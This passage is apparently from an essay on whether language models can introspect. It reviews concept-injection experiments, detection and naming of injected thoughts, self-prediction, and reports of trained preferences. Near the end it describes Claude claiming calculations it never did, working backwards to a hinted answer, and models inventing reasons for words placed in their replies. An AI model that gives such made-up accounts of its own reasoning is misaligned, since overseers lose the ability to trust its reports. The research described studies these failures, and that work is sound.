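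He and Wu therefore choose a replacement that makes each possibility predict a different answer. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They insert the message from the second story into the first. If the network still answers "room", the message had no effect. "Kitchen" means that the network passed on a ready-made answer, and "hospital" means that it combined Bill's name with his location in the original story. Their own small language models gave the combined answer in 97 per cent of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one passed on ready-made answers and the other combined information. Measuring accuracy, making an ordinary exchange and cutting the channel between the parts had all failed to distinguish these two models.

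The same doubt applies to the spider experiment, since "six" could come from looking up an ant's legs or from an ant vector that already contains the answer. It applies less to the exchanges of France for China, because a vector that contained only "Beijing" could not also supply the right language and continent. He and Wu's method could settle this for a large model. An experimenter could take the ant representation from a prompt about what ants eat and insert it into the question about legs. The model would output a food if the representation carried a ready-made answer, and "six" if the model used the representation to reason. The experimenter could then ask the model which animal it had been thinking of.

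## Can models identify a concept that experimenters have put into their activations?

Lindsey asked models about their own states, whereas the experiments on spiders and Spanish mostly asked about the world. He chose a concept that nothing in the text suggested, added it to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it could detect the addition and identify the concept. Someone who read only the conversation could do no better than guess, though they could work out which animal spins webs.

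### Lindsey's experiment

The main experiment had five steps.

1. Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, such as "bread".
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
4. On injection trials, he added one of the vectors at a chosen layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he added nothing.
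5. Another language model judged the reply. A success had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

The last condition excludes replies in which a model works out the answer from its own words. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer.

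Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials with the best settings, which included adding the vector about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 control trials, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. Guessing cannot explain these results, since a guesser would raise false alarms and would seldom name the right word. In some failed trials, the concept still affected the reply. With the vector for "ocean", for example, a model denied detecting a thought and then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey made the vectors too strong, the model talked about the concept as if it were real, claiming for instance to see a speck of dust.

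Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to anything. He added them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The second was that the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still detected 18 per cent of injections.

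The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 replies in 50 suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey tested whether adding a vector for a word such as "bread" to a model's activations has the same effect as putting the word in its prompt. He showed models a sentence and added the vector for an unrelated word at the sentence's tokens. He then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence. A judge matched the named word to a list of ten, so a random answer had a 10% chance of being right. Every model got both tasks right well above chance, which means that the injected concept did not simply overwrite the text. The Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction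 to answer immediately.

In another test, which did not mention injected thoughts, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Normally the model said it was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason.

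Adding the same vector after the word appeared did not have this effect. So the model's judgment about its intentions depends partly on what its activations represented before the word appeared, not only on the text of the conversation. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, earlier than in the main experiment, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

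The model's claim to have meant "bread" was false, although its method would normally give the right answer. This looks like the kind of brute error that Burge thought impossible in authoritative self-knowledge, unless tampering with activations counts as making the model malfunction.

### Noticing a change and naming it

Lindsey's main test combines two tasks, detecting that a concept has been injected and naming that concept. A model might do either without the other.

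*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested models with a different architecture. The researchers began the answer for the model, writing that it detected an injected thought and that the thought was about the word, then checked how it ranked possible next words. The injected concept ranked first for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. Without the injection, one of these concepts, "lightning", ranked 18,967th in the first model and 25,338th in the second. Because the researchers had already written that the model detected a thought, the test shows only that the models could supply the word.

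Lindsey did not find naming surprising either, because the model may just be translating the injected concept directly into words, which he does not count as introspection. Detection is harder to explain. The concept of bread doesn't imply that someone has injected a thought, so the model has to do further processing to answer "yes". Morris and Plunkett, who raised the worry about causal bypassing, therefore regard detection as the strongest existing test against it.

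### Why so many models say "apple"

The opposite combination, detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept, is common. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect between 4 and 54 per cent of injections but correctly named only 1 to 14 per cent. For Llama, the ranges were 4 to 32 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

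Some of the detections are suspect. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought of its own more often than that, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the result.

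Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases (75 per cent) where it named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and fall back on a default word. They think the models name the right concept only when the vector itself leads them to say it.

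Models with partial access to the content would probably give some near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". The apparent absence of near misses is weaker evidence against such access than it seems, because the judge was told to be extremely lenient and may have counted some of them as correct.

Three further experiments tried to separate detection from naming.

- **A visible hint.** Before the question, the researchers made the model say the injected word, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6 to 24 per cent. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. The hint alone never caused a false alarm.
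- **Stopping early.** When the researchers stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but in the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after 15 to 43 words on average depending on the layer, as if the vector needed time to push the model off its default.

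The second result is limited because stopping early made no significant difference to naming in the earlier layers tested, including the one where Qwen detected injections most often. At those layers, whatever allowed the model to name the concept was in place before it replied.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also removed the injection before the model answered, so it had to rely on what it had stored. Their Qwen model identified "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time, but it also chose "programming" 43 per cent of the time when they had injected something else. The results for "love" are more informative because, although the model was right only 39 per cent of the time, it chose "love" about eight times as often when it had been injected as when it had not. For cats, bread and death, the model showed little or no ability to identify the concept.

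Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection might leave a trace that makes a word more likely without the model recognising the concept. That could be so, but it would only explain how the content reaches the answer, and for some concepts the content does reach it. "Largely independent of content" therefore describes the evidence better than "content-agnostic".

### A combination that Burge's account does not allow

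On Burge's account, Oscar could not know that he was having a certain thought without knowing which thought it was, because his judgment takes its content from the thought and could not be made without that content. He could still make the bare cogito judgment, "I am thinking," but that cannot be false, whereas "I detect an injected thought" would be false on a control trial, where nothing is injected.

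The question was about something already present before the reply, so it isn't enough for a defender of Burge to point out that a model that says "the thought is about apples" is representing apples by the time it says so. Macdonald's distracted driver is a similar case, and Joe, who knew there was an opera he wanted to see before he could name it, is a closer one. The injection results fit Macdonald's picture of two causally linked states much better than they fit containment. They don't refute Burge, because his argument didn't cover reports of this kind.

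The results also show that parts of the same sentence can have different sources. In "I detect an injected thought about apples", the first half depends on the altered activations, so it is a kind of readout, but it reflects only that they are unusual, not what they represent. "Apples" is a separate description, since the model would probably have said it whether the injected concept was bread or lightning. If the model had correctly said "bread", the word might have come straight from the injected vector. A correct report could therefore combine a readout of the disturbance with a direct translation of the concept, without the model representing bread as the thing it had detected.

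### How the answer "yes" comes about

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts to trace how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects a concept put into its activations. They focused on the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, and used a separately trained approximation of those parts to break their processing into "features", each of which responds to a particular pattern. They describe three stages of detection.

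1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers" in the layers immediately after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of these, each sensitive to changes in a particular direction. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to general things like interjections.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are active by default and push the model towards answering "no".
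3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

The researchers then reset the 200 most influential gates to the values they have without an injection, while leaving the injected vector in place. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the researchers supplied the "yes" for the model, its rate of naming the right concept fell less, from 58 to 46 per cent. So the model still had most of the information it needed to name the concept, even though it now rarely reported an injection.

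This helps explain the "apple" answers. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, so the process is sensitive to content at the start. But the carriers all act on the same gates, so the part of the mechanism that produces the answer "yes" has lost most of the information about which concept was responsible.

The gates develop during the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma answered that it detected a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not experimenters had inserted one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

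Assistant training also seems to hide some of this ability. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how readily a model says "yes" as much as what it can detect.

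### Reporting where the change was

Anything that makes a model more likely to say "yes" can distort its answers to yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that this explains part of models' success at detecting changes, but not their success on a harder task with ten sentences. Zou and colleagues avoided the problem with the task described earlier, in which the model must say which of ten labelled words they altered, or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not use anything it had already written in that reply.

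The models' average accuracies don't show how much accuracy varied between versions of the task. Gemma scored 84 per cent when the labels were digits in order, but 39 per cent when they were number words in random order. Llama also often reported a concept when the researchers had not added one. With shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of these prompts.

Zou and colleagues tested how the gate heads, which affect whether a model reports a change, work together with the router heads, which affect the position it names. In a run with no injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the injection at another. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model named each position. On most of the remaining trials, the models answered "none".

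| Position named | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one supplied to the router heads | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.1 |
| The one supplied to the gate heads | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Each of the other eight, on average | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The position that the models named depended on the router heads, but these heads alone did not reliably produce a report. The researchers left the injection in place and set the router heads' outputs to those from an injected run, but reset the gate heads. Qwen then answered "none" on 76 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent normally. Gemma's rate rose from 24 to 74 per cent and Llama's from 25 to 54 per cent.

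Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered for detection. Their result probably differs from Zou and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Macar and colleagues continued the injection up to the point where the model answers, so nothing had to carry the signal there. Zou and colleagues altered an earlier word, so attention heads had to carry the signal forward. Both studies still found one mechanism that controls whether the model reports a change and another that supplies the details.

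Zou and colleagues asked models to report where the change was, but never to name the concept. A model could do this task perfectly without any access to what the added vector represents. So the task provides good evidence that models are sensitive to an internal change, but it does not test whether a report reuses the content of the state it describes.

### Altered activations or an altered prompt?

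Singh and colleagues suspected that models were detecting irregularities in general rather than changes to their activations. They added a third type of trial in which they left the activations unchanged and began the prompt with a long series of sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi." A model that specifically detects injections should not report one in these trials.

When models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called the altered prompt an injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 49 per cent of trials with an altered prompt and 11 per cent of trials with a real injection. The researchers then allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded to one version of this question, in percentages.

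| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Altered the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

When there was a real injection, Llama was almost equally likely to blame the prompt. It still reported an injected thought more than twice as often for real injections as for altered prompts. With another wording, it did no better than chance. None of the models that had passed the two-answer test could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

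Zou and colleagues answer this criticism with two controls. In the first, they replaced a word in the list with a concept's name or a random word and left the activations unchanged. Models named the position of the replaced word on only 1 to 11 per cent of trials, so an odd word in the text was not enough to produce a report. The second control is the comparison with random vectors, which they take to rule out a general anomaly detector.

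Neither control fully answers Singh and colleagues. One out-of-place word in a list is a much smaller irregularity than a page of sentences about sushi. The comparison with random vectors is also uneven, because the researchers screened a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts whose positions the model reported best but didn't screen the random vectors. The result shows that models respond to some directions and not others, but not that they respond because of what those directions mean. Lindsey's random vectors also produced claims of an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials at high strength.

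Zou and colleagues' better reply is that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, if the anomaly is internal and the model does not simply translate it into an answer. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model represents the anomaly as a fact about its own processing, but they concede that their three-way test cannot settle this. A model might pass the test by recognising some telltale sign of injection, or fail it despite monitoring its own states because it did not know where those states came from.

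A prompt full of references to sushi presumably makes a model represent sushi, so a model that reports an intrusive thought about sushi may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Burge's account of self-knowledge never required Oscar to know why he was thinking about water. The three-way test is a fair challenge to the claim that models detect *injections*, but a model could fail it and still report accurately what it is representing.

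### From planted states to ordinary ones

By planting a concept, experimenters create a known state that the conversation doesn't reveal, which they would otherwise lack. This is how Lindsey's experiment meets his grounding condition, at least on the trials where the model identifies the concept.

The planted states are very unlike ordinary ones, though. Models never encounter injections in training, and a concept vector may mean something to the model besides the concept the experimenter had in mind. The vectors can also be much larger than the activations they are added to. Zou and colleagues found that their task worked best when the vector was three to six times as large. In Llama and Gemma, they added it at the first layer, where altering the model's activations is little different from altering its input.

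A deeper difficulty is that a mechanism that detects anomalies wouldn't respond to ordinary states. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections because the activations don't fit the rest of the context. But when a model answers a question about the animal that spins webs, its representation of a spider does fit the context. Success at detecting planted concepts is therefore poor evidence that the model could report that representation. A model that fails to detect them might still report ordinary states by a route that doesn't involve the gates, so failure is equally poor evidence that it couldn't.

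The test with the word "bread" written into the reply comes closer to ordinary use. In the trials without an injection, the model judged an unaltered state and correctly said the word was not its own. The injections then showed that such judgments draw on earlier activations. The test that replaced soccer with rugby also began with a concept the model had chosen itself. In both tests, the model reported on something it was already doing and did not have to notice that a concept had been injected.

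## Do models describe their preferences, knowledge and methods from what actually drives them?

People who ask a language model about itself usually want to know about something more lasting than one activation, such as its preferences, knowledge or methods. Reporting these doesn't make the report true, just as Oscar's belief that tap water is safe doesn't make the water safe. A model can print "I prefer quiet flats" and still choose noisy ones. Researchers can check the report against the model's behavior, but a match doesn't show whether the preference produced the report or the model arrived at a true description some other way.

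### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour. Typically, a model had to predict the second character of the reply it would give if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of this training. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

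Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o, so greater capability alone does not explain the advantage in self-prediction. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap between its predictions of Llama and Llama's own.

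The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. None of the new examples included questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of that behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorised a description of its habits should have kept predicting the old ones.

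Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by **self-simulation**, in which a model computes the answer it would give and outputs only the second character. This resembles Evans's way of answering a question about one's beliefs by considering the world. It would be a case of reuse, because the computation that would have produced "Fuji" also supplies the report. They did not examine the models' internals to confirm this, but it fits the failures they found. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, both of which depend on text too long to compute before replying.

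Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest how a model could predict itself better than another model does without introspecting. Two models with different training differ in many ways, so each may predict itself better simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. Similarly, a woman might predict her identical twin's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her twin's mind. GPT-4o's ability to follow its own changed behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the model was very similar before and after the change.

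Song, Mahowald and Hu, who also worked on the temperature study, ran a test that accounts for resemblance between models. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and asked the model which was better English. If a model answers by drawing on its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's.

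A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than similarity alone would explain. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet asking the model and comparing its probabilities both identified the grammatical sentence more often than chance. The researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the better next word. They included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, so that a model's answers and probabilities could not agree merely because both were correct. The model still had no special advantage with its own probabilities.

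So these models seem to use one source of grammatical knowledge to write and another to answer questions about writing, which counts against reuse. This is weaker evidence about self-reports, because "Is this sentence acceptable in English?" is a question about English, which a model could answer correctly from grammar books in its training text. Song and colleagues also gave the models no practice. In the earlier study, until the researchers trained them, the models predicted their own behavior only about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

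### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A model can predict its own answer without knowing why it would give that answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe what drove their choices. The researchers created the models' preferences themselves so that they would know which descriptions were right.

They invented 100 characters who each faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random preference weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

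```
score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5

x = the option's value on an attribute, on a common scale
w = the character's preference weight for that attribute
```

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The preference weights never appeared in the examples, and Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. They then had each model make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

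In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer their preferences from those choices. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights that fitted their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
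|---|---|---|
| Trained characters, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained characters, reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained characters, after further training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense does not explain the accurate reports about trained characters, because the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, could not guess the weights. The reports still had large errors, with a correlation of 0.54. Training on correct reports for half the characters reduced the errors for the other half, bringing the correlations close to the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, about 0.80.

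The results for new characters are less impressive than they look. Nobody had given these characters random tastes, so the models chose based on their assumptions about what such a person would like. A model that assumes most buyers want more space will tend to choose larger condos and to report that it values space. The report could then be right without depending on how the model chose.

It is also debatable whether these preferences belong to the model or to the character it plays. When the model is asked about its choices as Macbeth, it may be recalling a fact about Macbeth, as a reader can recall what Sherlock Holmes likes to smoke. That does not rule out reuse, since the model might also rely on that fact when it chooses. But "I weigh ceiling height at −60" would then describe the model only in its role as Macbeth.

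### When the training teaches the description separately

Even for the random preferences, training might have produced the choices and the reports by separate routes. This would be causal bypassing, the problem that Morris and Plunkett raised in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

```
GROUNDED REPORT
  training --> preference --> choices
               preference --> report

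CAUSAL BYPASSING
  training --> preference --> choices
  training --> stored description --> report
```

In their example of a model trained to take risks, the stored description would be a belief such as "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped preferring risk, it would still hold that belief and report it. People can be right about themselves in the same way. Someone who has read that most people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind can correctly guess that they are doing so too, without having noticed it.

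Even an accurate stored description of this kind is separate from what drives the model's behaviour. It could mislead people in situations unlike those the model trained on, where the behaviour may change without the description changing. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that their training might have had this side effect. Their models report tastes that they cannot have learned from general knowledge, but this doesn't show whether a model uses the same record of Macbeth's tastes to make choices and to describe them, or a separate record for each.

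Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, produced a clear case of bypassing using a much simpler state. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the thousands of units in a layer, at a particular word. Experimenters know exactly where this state is and can set it to any value.

After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, most reports did not match the new value. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from the surrounding text, without relying on the neuron. The exceptions were mainly neurons in early layers at words close to the question, where the correlation between the reports and the new values reached 0.86.

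Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing the neuron's value at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. The reports of models trained this way tracked the changes much better. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, as one would expect if the models had stopped relying on clues in English. But training a model to report some neurons did not teach it to report others. Tang and colleagues add that their models only translate a state into a report, without the metacognitive representation that Lindsey requires.

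A model can estimate a neuron's value from the text because the value depends on the text. Macbeth's random tastes do not appear in the question, so Plunkett's models could not estimate them this way. But the neuron experiments show that training can make reports very accurate without making them depend on the state they describe. The rise from 0.54 to 0.74 after Plunkett's training on reports is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the reports had come to depend more on that state.

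### Choices become accurate before reports do

Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, repeated the experiment with characters' random preferences on Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals they could examine. They left each original model unchanged and trained an **adapter**, a set of small matrices that modify what the model's layers compute. The training examples contained only choices.

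They measured two correlations during training. *Choice accuracy* is the correlation between the intended preference weights and the weights fitted to the model's choices. *Report accuracy* is the correlation between those fitted weights and the weights the model reports. The table shows both for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Training step | Choice accuracy | Report accuracy |
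|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000 the model had mostly learned to choose as the characters would, but it could barely describe their preferences. After that, its reports improved greatly while its choices improved only a little. The first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) is an example of a disposition without an accurate description. It also makes it less likely that the examples taught the choice and its description together from the start, which would be a simple form of bypassing.

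Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative report accuracy, meaning they tended to report the reverse of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

To find out what had changed between the 32-billion-parameter model's two checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter from successive groups of layers. The model has 64 layers, and the later checkpoint's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first checkpoint's did. The researchers suggest that the model already had mechanisms for putting information into words, and that its reports became accurate once the preferences were stored early enough for those mechanisms to use. For example, if the model first computes Macbeth's preference about ceilings in layer 49, a mechanism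 in layer 38 can't use it.

The researchers tested a prediction of this explanation on a model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers. When they trained all the layers, the model chose well, but its reports were inaccurate. When they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Restricting training to later layers did not help, so the improvement wasn't just a result of training fewer layers.

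The delay may occur in only one family of models. In Gemma 4, report accuracy either rose together with choice accuracy or stayed low, though an accurate 31-billion-parameter model stored its preferences in similarly early layers. When the researchers let the Qwen checkpoints write out their reasoning before answering, the early collapse in report accuracy disappeared. Perhaps the models could try out some choices in their reasoning and infer their preferences from them, as an outsider would. Nobody has shown that they do this, but if they do, their written reports are a poor guide to what they can report directly.

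### Comparing what a choice and a report draw on

If accurate reports are grounded, the parts of the model that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on pairs of models. To make each pair, they took the two checkpoints, one that reported poorly and one that reported well, and gave each a small extra adapter with the same starting values. They trained both adapters on the same data, which showed the choices of one new character. They kept only the 32 pairs in which both models chose accurately but one scored below 0.3 for report accuracy and the other above 0.9.

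The researchers then used **attribution patching** to estimate how much each component contributes to an output, because switching off every component in turn would take far too many runs. They gradually turned up the whole extra adapter from off to on, and at each step they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction was to a tiny change in what each component added.

```
score of a component = average over the steps of
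    (what the component adds) × (how the error changes
                                 as that addition changes)

error = how far the prediction still is from the one
        the model makes with the adapter fully on
```

A component gets a strongly negative score if what it adds greatly reduces the error. Scoring the components once for choices and once for reports gives two lists of scores. The researchers compared the lists using **cosine similarity**, which is 1 when two lists are in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated.

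The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the components that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate reporters, the components for reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those for choosing peaked at layer 49. Their reports apparently drew on layers that held little information about their preferences.

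Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They switched on only the matrices in the extra adapter that had mattered most for choosing and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *reports* returned. They also switched on only those that had mattered most for reporting and measured the effect on the choices. Accurate reporters recovered the same share of the effect with 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than less accurate ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that choosing and reporting share a cause, because under causal bypassing the matrices behind the choices should do little for the reports.

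Similarity scores don't reliably identify which individual models report accurately, because scores varied widely within the accurate group. The standard deviation was 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the average for the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues therefore claim only to tell the groups apart. They regard a high score as good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but a low score as weak evidence that they aren't.

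If the similarity score measures whether a report is grounded, rather than whether it is accurate, then an accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator". Such a model would make up a plausible account of itself without realising it, and the account would happen to be true. In the terms used for the spider question, it would be giving a correct separate description. The low scores might also just be noise, and the study offers no way to tell which explanation is right.

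Some of the difference in similarity might also come from the extra training itself, because every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier. Another analysis avoided this problem by comparing the 100 original characters within the earlier checkpoint. Similarity tended to be higher for the characters the model described more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.38. The main result therefore depends heavily on the comparison between two checkpoints of one model.

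In the spider experiments, one active representation could supply both an answer and a report. Here, the model chooses in one conversation and reports in another, so it has to compute its preferences afresh each time, although the accurate reporters draw on the same source for both tasks. This is the right kind of sharing for a lasting preference, which persists between choices, but it doesn't guarantee that the report describes what happened on any particular occasion.

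### Carrying the one

Some processes leave a model with nothing suitable to report. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model computes the sum along two paths at once. One estimates the answer's approximate size, the other works out its exact last digit, and together they give 95.

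When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude says it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers found that it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic because those explanations don't describe how a network adds.

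This is an unusually pure case of a separate description. If the model had added by carrying, it would probably have given the same explanation and been right. The explanation could be wrong without any malfunction, since the model had learned both to add and to explain addition quite well. However, the example covers only one sum in one model, and Anthropic warns that its methods capture only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. They might have missed some trace of carrying, though the two paths Anthropic found are enough to account for the answer.

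The contrast with the characters' preferences may arise because the two kinds of report require different information. A model can report how much Macbeth cares about ceilings using the same stored information that it uses to choose. It would need a representation of the procedure to explain how it added two numbers, and a network can carry out a procedure without representing it. Evans's method doesn't help either. A model can find out what it thinks 36 plus 59 is by adding them again, but repeating the sum reveals nothing more about how it added them.

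When a model writes out its working, the written steps sometimes become part of the process that produces its answer. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 on the way, as its written steps implied. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the written steps could easily have believed that they showed how Claude reached its answer.

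## If a report reuses a representation, does it also inherit its content?

Suppose experimenters proved that a model's self-report uses the same activations that produced its answer. The report and the answer would then share a vehicle, but Burge's argument concerns content. Sharing a vehicle gives them the same content only if whatever fixes that content stays the same in both uses.

### Where a representation gets its content

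Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that theories of what an internal state represents often rely on one or both of two principles. Under the first, a state represents what it carries information about, so a pattern that became active in training whenever the text concerned spiders represents spiders. Under the second, what a state represents depends on how it is used, so a pattern represents spiders if it leads a model to count eight legs and mention webs. Researchers apply the first principle when they look for the text that activates a pattern, and the second when they alter the pattern and see what the model does.

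If a representation's content depended only on the information it carries, a report that reused the representation would always inherit its content, because a pattern has the same history wherever the model uses it. If content also depends on how the model uses the pattern, inheritance is less certain. Sailors take a lit lighthouse as a warning of rocks, while the keeper's family may take it as a sign that he is at work. Similarly, a pattern might stand for spiders when a model counts legs and for something vaguer, such as small creatures, when the model reports what it is thinking about.

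A pattern's content is unlikely to shift from task to task in simple cases. If it did, swapping France for China would not have produced consistent answers about the capital, language and continent.

However, consistent answers can't show which thing in the world a pattern is about. Two models, unlike two people, can be exact duplicates. Suppose two developers start from the same random numbers and train on identical texts that mention chicory only in remarks such as "chicory is delicious". British people wrote one set of texts and Americans wrote the other. The finished models are identical, so no experiment on their activations could tell them apart, but an externalist should say that their "chicory" representations are about different plants. As Chalmers points out, if externalism is true, an interpreter needs to know about a system's environment as well as its computations.

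This is compatible with inheritance. If self-ascriptions reuse inner states, each model's self-ascription would be about the same plant as the state it reuses, just as Oscar and Twin Oscar each ascribe the right thought to themselves. A problem arises when one model has to deal with both communities.

### A British representation and an American question

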